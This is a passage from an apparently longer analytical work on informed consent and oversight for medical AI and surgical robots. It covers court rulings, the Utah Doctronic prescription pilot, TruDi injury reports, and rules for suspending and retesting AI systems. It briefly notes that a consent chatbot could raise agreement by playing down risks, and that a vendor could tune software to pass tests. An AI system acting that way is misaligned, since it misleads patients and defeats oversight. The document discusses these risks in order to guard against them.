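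The best-known American statement of the patient's test is the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). A 19-year-old clerk with back pain had an operation on his spine, fell from his hospital bed the next day, and within hours could not move his legs. His surgeon had not told him that such operations cause paralysis in about 1% of cases, because he thought the news might put patients off surgery they needed. The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to disclose, and said that following one would let the profession decide what patients are told. They held that a risk is material, and the doctor must disclose it, if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant when deciding whether to have the treatment.

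The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which tends to produce large babies. There was a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, because serious injury to the baby was rare and she expected most women who heard of the risk to ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was short of oxygen for up to 12 minutes and was left with cerebral palsy.

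Montgomery lost in the lower courts, which asked what responsible doctors would have told her, but she won in the Supreme Court. The court ruled that doctors must disclose material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to find it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. A violinist, for example, might care a great deal about a small risk of a numb fingertip that would matter little to most people. The judges added that percentages alone cannot settle whether a risk is material, and that a doctor does not meet the duty by reciting technical details and collecting a signature.

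The older test works badly for a new robot because, as Cohen points out, doctors have no settled practice yet on what to tell patients about it. A court can still ask what a reasonable patient would want to know, even if the robot was on its first day of use.

A surgeon who believes that a robot is safer may, like the obstetrician, avoid mentioning it in case the patient refuses. In both cases, the judges let a doctor withhold information if hearing it would seriously harm the patient, but not because it might lead the patient to a choice the doctor dislikes. A doctor can also respect a patient's wish not to hear the risks.

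### The Robodoc ruling

A German case directly concerns a robot that cut bone. In September 1995 a surgeon fitted a woman's artificial hip using Robodoc, a computer-controlled milling machine and forerunner of TSolution One. The operation took five and a half hours. The implant went in accurately, but the operation damaged a nerve, and she has had trouble with her leg and foot ever since. She sued, lost twice, and appealed to the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, which ruled in *VI ZR 323/04* (2006).

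The judges first considered whether the doctors should have offered the robot at all. Doctors may use a new method only if a responsible comparison with standard treatment justifies it. The comparison must cover the expected benefits and the known and suspected drawbacks. The claimant had not shown that the doctors' comparison was faulty.

The judges then considered what the doctors had told the patient. She knew that she could have the operation by hand or by robot, that the robot was new, and what its known advantages and drawbacks were. However, doctors had first tried Robodoc on patients in 1992, and this clinic had used it only since 1994. With a standard treatment, a doctor need not add that unknown risks can always emerge, since this would only worry the patient. The judges held that with a method as new as this one, the doctor must make it unmistakably clear that there may be risks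 nobody knows about yet. Nobody had told her that, so the doctors had breached their duty.

She still lost the case. One doctor had explained which nerves the operation could damage and how that would affect her legs, although he was describing the conventional operation. Another had raised the risk of nerve damage again two days before surgery. She had therefore accepted the risk of the injury she suffered, and the court would not award damages because of other risks that had never materialised.

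This part of the ruling disadvantages patients. The claimant argued that the longer operation made nerve damage more likely, but the court did not decide whether she should have been told this. It noted that no reliable comparison of the two methods existed in 1995, and that a study finding more nerve complications with Robodoc appeared only in 2003. But a patient who accepts a 1 in 100 risk of nerve damage has not necessarily accepted a 1 in 20 risk. Most injuries from surgical robots will be of familiar kinds, such as bleeding or a clip on the wrong duct, so patients may seldom win compensation under the duty to warn of unknown risks. A careful surgeon should say that the robot may have unknown risks and may make the known ones more or less likely.

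Later German cases make it harder to avoid the warning. In *VI ZR 198/09* (2010), the Bundesgerichtshof held that the lack of reported cases of paraplegia after a treatment did not make the risk merely theoretical. *Haftung bei Neulandmethode* (2022), a commentary on a case about an artificial spinal disc, explains that a treatment can still count as new when the device has a CE mark, though not every change of material makes it new. By the same reasoning, a software update that corrects a robot's display would probably not need a fresh warning, while one that lets the robot choose where to cut probably would.

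### When a doctor must disclose the use of AI

Most medical AI only advises, and Cohen argues that US law generally does not require a doctor to tell patients about it. A doctor who recommends an operation may be drawing on a half-remembered lecture, a journal article and her last 30 patients. No court expects her to list these sources, and he thinks a judge would probably treat software as another one. It also doesn't matter much that she can't explain how the software works. Doctors prescribe drugs whose trials they have never read, because they have good reason to trust whoever checked them.

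He sees a stronger case for disclosure in a few situations:

- the patient asks, and the doctor gives a false answer
- the software is opaque and nobody has good evidence that it is reliable
- the doctor adopts its recommendation more or less automatically
- the hospital bought it to save money rather than to improve care.

Some of the cases he discusses suggest that his argument is weaker for a robot that operates. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), Oklahoma's Supreme Court held that a surgeon needs the patient's consent before a non-doctor performs significant parts of an operation, exposing the patient to greater risk. A Pennsylvania court let a patient sue when he had agreed to one surgeon and another began the operation. If patients are entitled to know which person is operating, they have a good claim to know that a machine is doing part of the work. A hospital could reply that a robot is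 an instrument like a stapler, which nobody asks patients to consent to. That reply is fair when the surgeon directs every movement, but less convincing when the robot decides where to place a clip.

The law is less settled on whether surgeons must disclose their own experience. Wisconsin's Supreme Court held in 1996 that a patient should have been told how little experience her surgeon had with a difficult brain operation, but most US courts that have considered the question disagree. In many states, then, a surgeon operating with a robot for only the second time may have no legal duty to say so. She should still tell the patient, because most patients would want to know.

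Several writers want more disclosure than Cohen finds in the law. Verdict's *Is Informed Consent Necessary When Artificial Intelligence Is Used for Patient Care* (2024) argues that working with an AI model differs from consulting a journal article, and that patients should know when it has shaped a recommendation. *Race in the Machine*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, objects that medical AI probably encodes centuries of unequal treatment, and that it is unjust to use it to manage the health of people of colour without telling them. The patient's test can already accommodate part of this objection, because a patient would reasonably want to hear about the risk if software is known to be less accurate for people like her. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, still describe US law as uncertain, and propose building on shared decision-making,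 in which doctor and patient decide together.

Some states have passed laws instead of waiting for the courts. A Texas law in force since January 2026 requires health providers to tell patients when they use AI in connection with a service or treatment, by the day it begins or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. Since January 2025, California has required a notice on messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed professional reviews them first. These laws require notice that AI is being used, but a line on an admission form does not explain what a robot will do to patients or let them choose to go without it.

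In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 US adults in December 2022, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment, and 59% would not want an AI-based robot used in their own surgery. The survey predates most of today's AI systems. It also measured general attitudes, so it does not show which facts would change a patient's mind about a particular operation.

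A doctor could use the following as a working rule where no statute demands more.

| What the AI does | What to tell the patient |
|---|---|
| Sharpens a scan that the doctor reads herself | A truthful answer if the patient asks |
| Gives advice that the doctor weighs with other evidence | That she used software, if it had a real influence on her recommendation |
| Gives advice that the doctor follows but cannot check | That the advice came from software, and how well it has done in similar patients |
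| Acts on the patient's body | What it will do alone, its risks, and the alternative without it |

### What to say before a robot places a clip

Hashimoto and colleagues recommend that surgeons explain what the AI does, how they can override it, what new risks it brings, how much experience they have with it, and how care would differ without it. They warn that some patients will expect a futuristic operation free of errors, while others will fear the machine. A plain description helps both. For the imaginary clip robot, with invented figures, it might go like this:

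> I'm going to take out your gallbladder through small cuts, and I'd like to use a robot for one step. I will find the two tubes we need to close and check each one myself. The robot will then move in and close the clips without my hands on it. I'll do all the cutting. Surgeons have used this version of the robot on 240 patients, including 30 at this hospital, 12 of whom were mine. None of the 240 had an injury to the main bile duct, which is the most serious thing that can go wrong. That injury happens in about 1 in 200 to 1 in 300 operations, so we can't yet say whether the robot makes it more or less likely. Because the robot is new, it may also have risks that nobody has discovered. I'll be watching the whole time, and I can stop the robot until a clip closes. If I stop it, I'll finish by hand. You can have the same operation without the robot. I would place the clips myself, you wouldn't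 wait any longer, and I'd still be your surgeon. What matters most to you in deciding?

The sentence about 240 patients needs the most careful wording, because "no injuries so far" sounds like proof of safety. 240 operations without an injury cannot rule out an injury rate of 1.2%, more than twice the usual 0.5%. A robot with the usual rate would have about a 30% chance of the same record. Most patients don't need the arithmetic, but they should be told that 240 operations are too few to show whether the robot is safe. The total should include only operations done with the current version of the software.

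The surgeon must not promise more control than she has. "I can stop it at any time" would be false for a clip that has already closed, and misleading for a robot cutting beside a tumour she can't see. If she has never had to take over from the robot in a real operation, she should say so.

The offer of an alternative must also be real. If refusing the robot means waiting four months or travelling to another city, the patient should know, and the hospital should consider whether she is free to refuse. The surgeon should talk with her days before the operation and leave time for questions. The surgeon can then ask her to describe in her own words what the robot will do. If she says the surgeon will be steering it, the surgeon needs to explain again.

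### Two patients with the same prediction

The choice of treatment belongs to the patient even when software predicts the benefit perfectly. In an invented example, two men of the same age have the same early prostate cancer, and software correctly predicts the same results for both. Out of 100 men like them, six will die of the cancer within ten years if doctors only monitor it, and four if surgeons remove the prostate. The operation will leave 15 of the 100 with lasting incontinence.

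Let *w* be how bad a man thinks lasting incontinence would be, as a fraction of how bad he thinks it would be to die of the cancer. Per 100 men, the expected harm is 4 + 15*w* with surgery and 6 with monitoring, so surgery is better for him if

*w* < 2/15, or about 0.13

One of the men has young children and would put up with a lot for a better chance of seeing them grow up. He puts *w* at 0.05, which makes the harm 4.75 with surgery and 6 without it, so he should have the operation. The other man loves long walks with friends and dreads incontinence. He puts *w* at 0.3, which makes the harm 8.5 with surgery, so he should choose monitoring. A program that recommended surgery to both men because it saves lives would be wrong about the second, even if its predictions were correct.

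A developer could have the program ask each patient for *w* and calculate the result. This might help some people think, but the answer often depends on the question's wording, and many patients find out what they care about only by talking it over. The formula also leaves out whatever its author did not think of, such as a fear of anaesthetics or a daughter's wedding in June. A patient who sees the result and still prefers the other option has not made a mistake. The patient may also decide to wait for another test, since he or she is the one who will live with the delay.

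Montgomery's obstetrician was in a similar position to the program. She was right that severe injury to the baby was unlikely. But Lady Hale, one of the judges, wrote that a patient may weigh her own values alongside the medical evidence, whether they lead her to accept the risks of a natural birth or to avoid them. A patient may therefore refuse treatment by a robot, but she cannot make a doctor provide it, or any other treatment, if the doctor considers it futile or inappropriate.

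### Emergencies and patients who cannot decide

An unconscious patient who is bleeding to death cannot consent to treatment. The D.C. Circuit allowed doctors to treat a patient without consent if she cannot give it and the harm from not treating her is imminent and greater than the harm the treatment might cause. Doctors should still try to reach a relative if there is time.

The emergency exception to consent covers the treatment the patient urgently needs, which may not include the robot. If a surgeon in the room can stop the bleeding by hand, the emergency justifies an operation but does not justify using a new machine with unknown risks. Using the robot requires a separate reason, such as good evidence that it works better or faster, or that no one else is there who can do the job.

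Some devices will act in foreseeable emergencies. A patient with an implanted defibrillator agrees in advance to shocks she will receive while unconscious, so her doctor has to explain that the device will deliver them without further consent. She can later decide against the shocks, for example when she is dying of another illness. A patient under anaesthetic can't change her mind during an operation, so the surgeon should settle with her beforehand what she wants done if the robot stops, including whether she accepts open surgery.

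A patient's capacity to consent depends on the decision and can change from day to day. A confused patient may be able to choose between two painkillers but not to weigh an experimental operation. If her confusion comes from an infection and the operation can wait, the team should treat the infection before asking her. If she will not recover in time, someone with legal authority decides for her, guided by what she would have wanted or, if nobody knows, by her interests. Parents usually decide for a young child. Whoever decides needs the same information the patient would, including that the robot is new.

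Software trained on other people's choices might predict what a patient like her would prefer. Her family could consider that prediction alongside what they know of her, but it should not outweigh something she said herself. The software would predict the same preference for the two men with prostate cancer.

### Consent conversations with a chatbot

Hospitals could also use software to hold the consent conversation. In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) consider a hypothetical chatbot called Consent-GPT, which would talk to patients in the weeks before surgery and let them ask questions at home as often as they liked. They cite a randomised trial in which language models gave clinical information about as well as doctors and improved patients' understanding of what they needed to know. They also note that doctors' explanations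 are sometimes incomplete or biased. No regulator had approved such a tool when they wrote.

One proposal would set the amount of human oversight by the tool's risk, calculated by multiplying the probability of a harm, its severity and the uncertainty about both. It is sensible to treat a tool as riskier when uncertainty is greater, but the proposal also multiplies the expected benefit by uncertainty. As written, the formula would make a poorly tested chatbot look both more dangerous and more useful, and the two effects could cancel out. A hospital should give less weight to benefits that are uncertain.

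Chatbots are good at the parts of consent that take patience, such as explaining the operation in the patient's own language or answering the same question five times. They can also state falsehoods fluently. If a chatbot wrongly told 1% of patients that the surgeon controls the robot throughout, a hospital treating 1,000 patients a year would misinform ten of them. The surgeon could catch most of these errors by asking each patient to explain the plan back.

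The surgeon also needs to know what the patient told the chatbot. Suppose a patient types that she sings for a living and is worried about the breathing tube. Under the second part of the Montgomery test, a court could well decide that the surgeon should have known this, because it was in the hospital's records. The surgeon should therefore receive the transcript with the patient's concerns marked, and have time to read it.

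A robot's manufacturer should not supply the chatbot that explains the robot to patients, because the manufacturer gains whenever a patient agrees. Whoever supplies the chatbot, the hospital should test it on people similar to its patients and measure what they understand afterwards. The proportion who consent is a poor measure, since a chatbot could raise it by playing down the risks. The patient should make the decision in a final conversation with someone who can change the plan.

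### Why consent does not make an untested system acceptable

Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) argue in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that warning patients, however frankly, does not entitle a hospital to use a robot without adequate evidence. Consent makes some otherwise wrongful actions permissible, such as cutting someone open, but it does not make a poorly tested tool any safer. Patients cannot check a robot's logs or notice that its tests left out difficult anatomy, so asking them to accept those gaps shifts the hospital's job of evaluating the robot to the people least able to do it.

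They apply this to Cohen's point that a doctor's duty to disclose AI is probably strongest when she lacks good reason to believe its recommendation. They think this makes sense legally, but that ethically a doctor with credible reason to think a tool is faulty should not ask for consent to use it.

They also separate choices that belong to the patient from features of the hospital that affect everyone. A patient can choose whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before an appointment, but she usually cannot opt out of software that scans every record for signs of sepsis, just as she cannot choose how the hospital sterilises its instruments. Her signature on a consent form would not reflect a choice about such features, so evidence and oversight have to protect her instead. A robot that places clips is the patient's choice as long as a surgeon can do the same step by hand.

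The main objection is that adults may take risks with their own bodies. Patients volunteer for early trials of untested treatments, and someone with no other option may reasonably accept a robot that has been tried only on animals. But consent is only one of the protections in a trial. Before anyone asks the patient, an ethics committee has examined the animal results and the plan for stopping, and the researchers have committed to recording what happens to her. The German judges in the Robodoc case followed the same order. They first asked whether the doctors were justified in offering the method, and then what the patient knew. The kidney-tumour robot hasn't been tested on tissue that bleeds, and a patient's consent can't make up for that, however eager she is to try it. The hospital should refuse, and tell her if a properly reviewed study opens.

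## Widening, narrowing and withdrawing authority in use

Even after a careful review, a hospital or regulator has only limited evidence when it authorizes a system to act, so it should expect to revise that authority. It can widen the authority by adding patients or actions, or by checking fewer decisions in advance, and it can also narrow or withdraw it. Utah planned its pilot of AI prescription renewals to widen the system's authority in steps. For TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, the harder question is when reports of harm justify reducing its authority.

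### What Utah allowed

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals renew a prescription. In October 2025 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state licensing division signed a contract with Doctronic, a telehealth company. The two agencies agreed not to enforce that rule against Doctronic's software for 12 months, with one possible extension. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

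The software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. The permitted list has about 190 drugs, including blood thinners, steroids and heart drugs. It also includes psychiatric drugs and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The list excludes injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics.

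A patient first proves who they are and photographs the label on the bottle. The software compares the label with Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. It then asks about side effects, new illnesses, other drugs, allergies and recent blood tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. It has to pass the case to a doctor if:

- the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines
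- the information conflicts, for example because Surescripts shows a newer prescription at a different dose
- the patient or the pharmacist asks for a doctor.

The contract reduces the doctors' role in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the software has issued it |
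| 3 | Everyone after that | A sample of 5% to 10% each month |

Moving in steps is sensible, and the first phase leaves no patient dependent on the software alone. The change from phase 1 to phase 2 is the largest, because in phase 2 the patient may already have taken the tablets by the time a doctor objects.

The weak point is how the state decides to move to the next stage. The contract lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass mark for any of them. One measure, the share of requests the software approves, would look better if the software became less careful.

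There is a good case for trying AI prescription renewals. Mello (2026) points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that many patients struggle to reach or pay for a doctor, that doctors handle many renewal requests unpaid, and that many long-term prescriptions hardly change. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that patients not taking their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. But people stop taking drugs for many reasons, including cost and side effects, and faster renewals would help with only some of them. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on the pilot's web page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

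### The results of May 2026

Utah released results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought the referral was appropriate in 69% of them and overcautious in 31%.

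Out of every 1,000 requests, the software would have renewed 720 prescriptions. In about 65 of those 720 cases, a doctor would have wanted to know more first.

TechTarget doesn't give the number of cases, and the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) says only that the number was limited. The pilot was still in phase 1, so if the state kept to the contract, the figures cover at most 250 patients. If 250 patients made one request each, there would be 180 recommended renewals, and the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 95%.

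The reviewers were doctors licensed in Utah. The contract refers to Doctronic's "in-house licensed physicians" and has the company report the agreement rates itself, so the reviewers probably worked for the company they were checking. If so, the review was not independent, though it may still have been honest.

*Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that agreement rose to 97% after a secondary review, but the 91% is the better figure to use. The state had told its Medical Licensing Board that cases of disagreement would be reviewed again. If only those cases were, the rate could rise but not fall, because nobody would have re-examined the renewals on which the first doctor and the software were both wrong.

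### Why agreement is not safety

The doctors based their decisions on information that the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor would not see that anything was missing, and the two would agree. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the example of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure, but the software cannot. A doctor reading the software's notes cannot measure it either.

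Automation bias may also raise the agreement rate if doctors see the software's recommendation first. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the Board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fair test of whether the software makes ordinary decisions, but two doctors who read the same incomplete notes will tend to miss the same things.

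To measure safety, someone would have to check how often patients later ended up in hospital, had a bad reaction or stopped the drug, and compare those rates with the rates among similar patients who renewed in the usual way. The office said it knew of no serious safety incidents, which is reassuring only if patients and their doctors would connect a harm with a renewal and report it. Doctronic graded the disagreements for risk and rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate", but the company should not grade its own errors.

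Even a perfect record in phase 1 would leave considerable uncertainty about the error rate. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, relaying a report by Politico, describes the threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. By the zero-failure formula, 250 renewals without an error would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 1.2%.

The contract is much looser, because it requires only 250 patients in total, and its list sorts the drugs into at least nine classes. An even split over nine classes would give about 28 patients each, and 28 renewals without an error would not rule out an error rate as high as 10%. That is close to no evidence of safety for blood thinners, where one bad renewal can cause a fatal bleed.

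### The Medical Licensing Board's demand for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it started. They argued that each renewal is a medical decision, in which someone should check the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who renew without that check can stay on an outdated treatment for years.

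The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI* (2026), the two agencies replied that a doctor was approving every renewal, several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also reminded the Board that its role was advisory.

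The state was right that suspension was not urgent while a doctor approved each renewal. But that argument covers only phase 1, and the Board's objections apply mainly to what comes later. The promise to act on missed benchmarks also means little if nobody has said what counts as missing one. Utah had ample power to stop the pilot, since the contract lets the office end it at any time and for any reason, but it had no rule for when to use that power.

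The Board's complaint about timing was stronger. The FDA told Politico that the matter was outside its purview, so the state's own experts were the main outside check before launch. If the Board had seen the drug list then, its members could have raised their concerns before any patient used the service.

### How the state narrowed the pilot

Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards objected to the pilot as a whole and to particular drugs. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed changes for several of those drugs.

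| Drug | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, and send any "yes" to a doctor. Start with 30 days' supply, require a visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year, with current laboratory results on file |
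| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | Never renew a short course. For long-term prednisone, require a visit at day 60 and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, which removes salt and water | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90 |

Flecainide is one of the drugs linked to extra deaths in the CAST trial. Doctors still prescribe it, but its safety depends on the condition of the patient's heart, which a questionnaire cannot establish.

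These changes are a good model for narrowing because the state could restrict the pilot without ending it, and each new check addresses a specific harm. But the memo also weakens the state's earlier assurances. It describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet calls for laboratory results before the software renews four of the drugs on it.

The memo is less strict about medical records. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug but not that their kidneys are failing. The office considered requiring access to the patient's full record, or a free video visit, before any renewal. It rejected this because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access. Instead, Doctronic would have to recommend one or the other and note why a patient declined.

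In support, the office noted that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without a doctor or a full record. But an emergency refill covers a gap between prescriptions, while this software is meant for people who repeatedly renew the same drug. Even according to the memo, a full record matters most in long-term disease. A reasonable compromise would be to allow patients without a record one 30-day renewal and require a visit before the next.

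The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service claimed the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", although it had bought malpractice insurance for the software. The memo proposed deleting the clause and exempting renewals from a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

The state later told the Board that it had removed one drug, clarified the process for others and started an independent evaluation. The slides give no results from that evaluation. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that two drugs were removed, rather than one.

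### Utah since October 2026

Phase 2 had apparently not begun by October 2026, when Origo reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the pilot as still running on 1 December. That was more than 12 months after the contract was signed, so the state has presumably extended it.

On 5 October the state widened its programme in other directions by announcing three more pilots, along with agreements that let two large health systems test AI tools. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that outside evaluators will help to oversee the work. August AI will renew prescriptions, as Doctronic does, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor exercises. Nolla Health goes further than Doctronic because its software chooses a new treatment.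 It examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes one of eight acne creams and gels.

The state seems to have learned from the dispute. Nolla met the Board before it got approval, and a doctor chosen by the Board will oversee the reviews. August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval before they reduce human oversight, so somebody must first decide that the evidence is good enough. Nolla's doctors will review prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients. A check that small could miss a 3% error rate, which is tolerable when the likely harm is dry or peeling skin.

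On 24 November the state published a draft law on AI in clinical care. As Nonalgorithmic describes it, a review would count as meaningful only if a licensed professional assessed the particular output for the particular patient before it took effect, with enough time and information to reject it. Checking a sample or checking afterwards would not count. By that standard, phases 2 and 3 of the Doctronic pilot involve no meaningful review. The draft would allow systems without meaningful review only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's, and no agreement could waive liability for malpractice.

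### TruDi and the reports of injury

Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi in 2021, about three years after the system went on sale. Reuters investigated what followed in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (February 2026).

FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. Reuters counted at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in cases where TruDi had allegedly misled the surgeon about the position of an instrument. One patient leaked the fluid that surrounds the brain, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

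The two patients who had strokes sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. In one suit, the plaintiff claims that the product was arguably safer before the change. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, denies the allegations. It told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury.

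Integra is right that such reports, like those about Abbott's glucose sensors, do not establish a cause. A surgeon can injure an artery even when the display is accurate, and an inaccurate display may have nothing to do with the AI. Some events also produce several reports, while many produce none.

#### Why a count of reports is not a rate

Whether the jump from 8 reports to 100 is alarming depends on how often surgeons used the device. If 20 hospitals had TruDi before the change and each used it for 100 operations a year, the 8 reports would come from 6,000 operations over three years, a rate of 1.3 per 1,000. The table shows three possibilities for the four years after the change, all with invented sales and the same 100 reports.

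| Hospitals using it after the change | Operations in four years | Reports per 1,000 operations | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16,000 | 6.3 | Nearly five times as high |
| 180 | 72,000 | 1.4 | About the same |
| 300 | 120,000 | 0.8 | Lower |

The same 100 reports could mean the device became more dangerous, stayed the same or became safer. We can't tell which without knowing the number of operations, which the maker is in the best position to estimate. A company that dismisses reports of harm should publish its estimate.

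Even a real rise in the rate would not prove that the AI was responsible. Surgeons may have started using TruDi for harder operations, or become more willing to report problems after hearing about the lawsuits. The fairest test would compare similar operations done over the same period in hospitals using the old software and hospitals using the new.

A hospital can act before it has that proof. If several reports describe a display that showed the instrument in the wrong place, the hospital can require a landmark check before any work near an artery, even when the surgeon has no doubts. It could also go back to the older software, if the maker still supports it, until someone has examined the reports. Switching off the system would need stronger evidence, because surgeons would lose whatever protection an accurate display gives.

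#### What recalls add

Recalls are better evidence than single reports because a company or regulator has concluded that something is wrong with the product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, examined 950 FDA-authorised AI devices. Sixty of them, or about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

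Recalls appear to cluster early partly because many AI devices were new when the study ended, and a device authorised the year before could only have had an early recall. A recall can mean anything from a corrected label to a withdrawn product, and a careful company may recall more readily than a careless one. Still, a hospital that buys a newly authorised device should watch it most closely in the first year.

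### Setting the rules before the first patient

Utah and TruDi both show how hard it is to agree on a response once people have taken sides. A hospital should therefore write its rules for narrowing, stopping and restoring authority when it writes the operating envelope.

#### What to log

The log needs every case in which staff used the system, including those in which nothing happened, because otherwise the hospital will have a count of problems and no rate. For each case it should record:

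- the software version and the information the system received
- what the system did, proposed or passed to a clinician
- what the clinician decided, and whether she decided before seeing the system's answer
- any takeover, and the reason for it
- how the patient was doing at a fixed time afterwards, such as 30 days.

The last item takes the most work and is the easiest to drop, but without it a hospital can measure only agreement, not safety. Utah's draft law would also make hospitals record whom to notify when a tool fails, and a nurse who sees a robot aim at the wrong duct should already know whom to tell.

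#### When to narrow or stop

Some events should lead to a fixed response, whoever is on duty.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The system acts outside its envelope, even if nobody is hurt | Suspend that action until someone finds out why |
| A patient is seriously harmed and the system may have contributed | Suspend that action the same day and review the case within a week |
| Errors reach a number fixed in advance | Narrow the authority, for example by requiring approval of each action |
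| The maker or a regulator warns about the version in use | Suspend the affected function |
| Staff stop recording outcomes for many patients | Return to the previous stage of review until the records are complete |

Suspending a system after every serious injury will sometimes stop a good one, because some bile duct injuries happen even without a robot. But surgeons can place clips by hand for a week with little harm, so suspending it is still worthwhile.

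Choosing how many errors should trigger a response takes some arithmetic. Suppose the imaginary clip robot proposed the wrong duct in 1% of operations during testing, and a surgeon rejected each wrong proposal. The hospital wants to know quickly if the rate has risen to 4%, so it counts the wrong proposals in every 100 operations.

| Act when wrong proposals reach | Chance of a false alarm (true rate still 1%) | Chance of catching a rise to 4% |
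|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 91% |
| 3 | 8% | 77% |
| 4 | 2% | 57% |

The number of wrong proposals that should trigger a response depends on how serious the consequences of a false alarm would be. If the response is a review of the recordings, two should be enough. If the hospital would send the robot back to its maker, it might wait for four. Researchers often insist on a false alarm rate below 5%, but here that limit would leave patients exposed to a faulty robot nearly half the time.

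#### Who may stop the system

Anyone in the room should be able to stop the system for the patient in front of them, without giving a reason first. Suspending it for the whole hospital should fall to a named person who is on duty or on call and whose budget does not depend on the system. The maker should also be able to suspend the system, since the maker may be the first to learn of a fault found at another hospital, but should never be the only one with that power.

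In Utah, a patient or pharmacist can send a single prescription renewal to a doctor, and the office or the company can end the whole pilot. Nobody with a clinical role can suspend one drug while the office investigates. Giving the Board that power for, say, 14 days would let doctors act on a warning sign and leave the final decision to the state.

Stopping a system must also be safe for the people who rely on it. If the renewal software were switched off on a Friday, some patients would run out of tablets. Utah's emergency refill rule would help, because it lets a pharmacist supply 30 days of most drugs while the patient finds a doctor. Switching off an implanted defibrillator could kill the patient, so narrowing its authority usually means reprogramming or replacing it.

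#### Retesting after an update

After an update, the evidence that justified a system's authority may no longer apply. Mello, quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny that the original received. Doctronic's contract describes regular updates and using patients' outcomes to further train the software, but it does not require the software to return to phase 1 after a change.

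A hospital should keep a set of difficult past cases, including every case the system got wrong, and test each new version on them before it goes live. The maker should not have access to this set, because it could tune the software to pass. If an update could change what the system decides, the new version should then run silently for a while and start again under closer review. An update that changes only the colour of a button does not need the silent run or closer review. The purchase contract should give the hospital the right to refuse an update or return to the previous version.

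#### Restoring authority

Someone must find the cause of a fault before the system regains its authority. A run of trouble-free operations is a poor reason to restore it, because a rare fault does not appear in most operations. Suppose a fault appears in 2% of operations and the maker's repair did nothing. The robot would still have a 55% chance of completing 30 operations without the fault appearing. It would take about 150 fault-free operations to bring that chance down to 5%.

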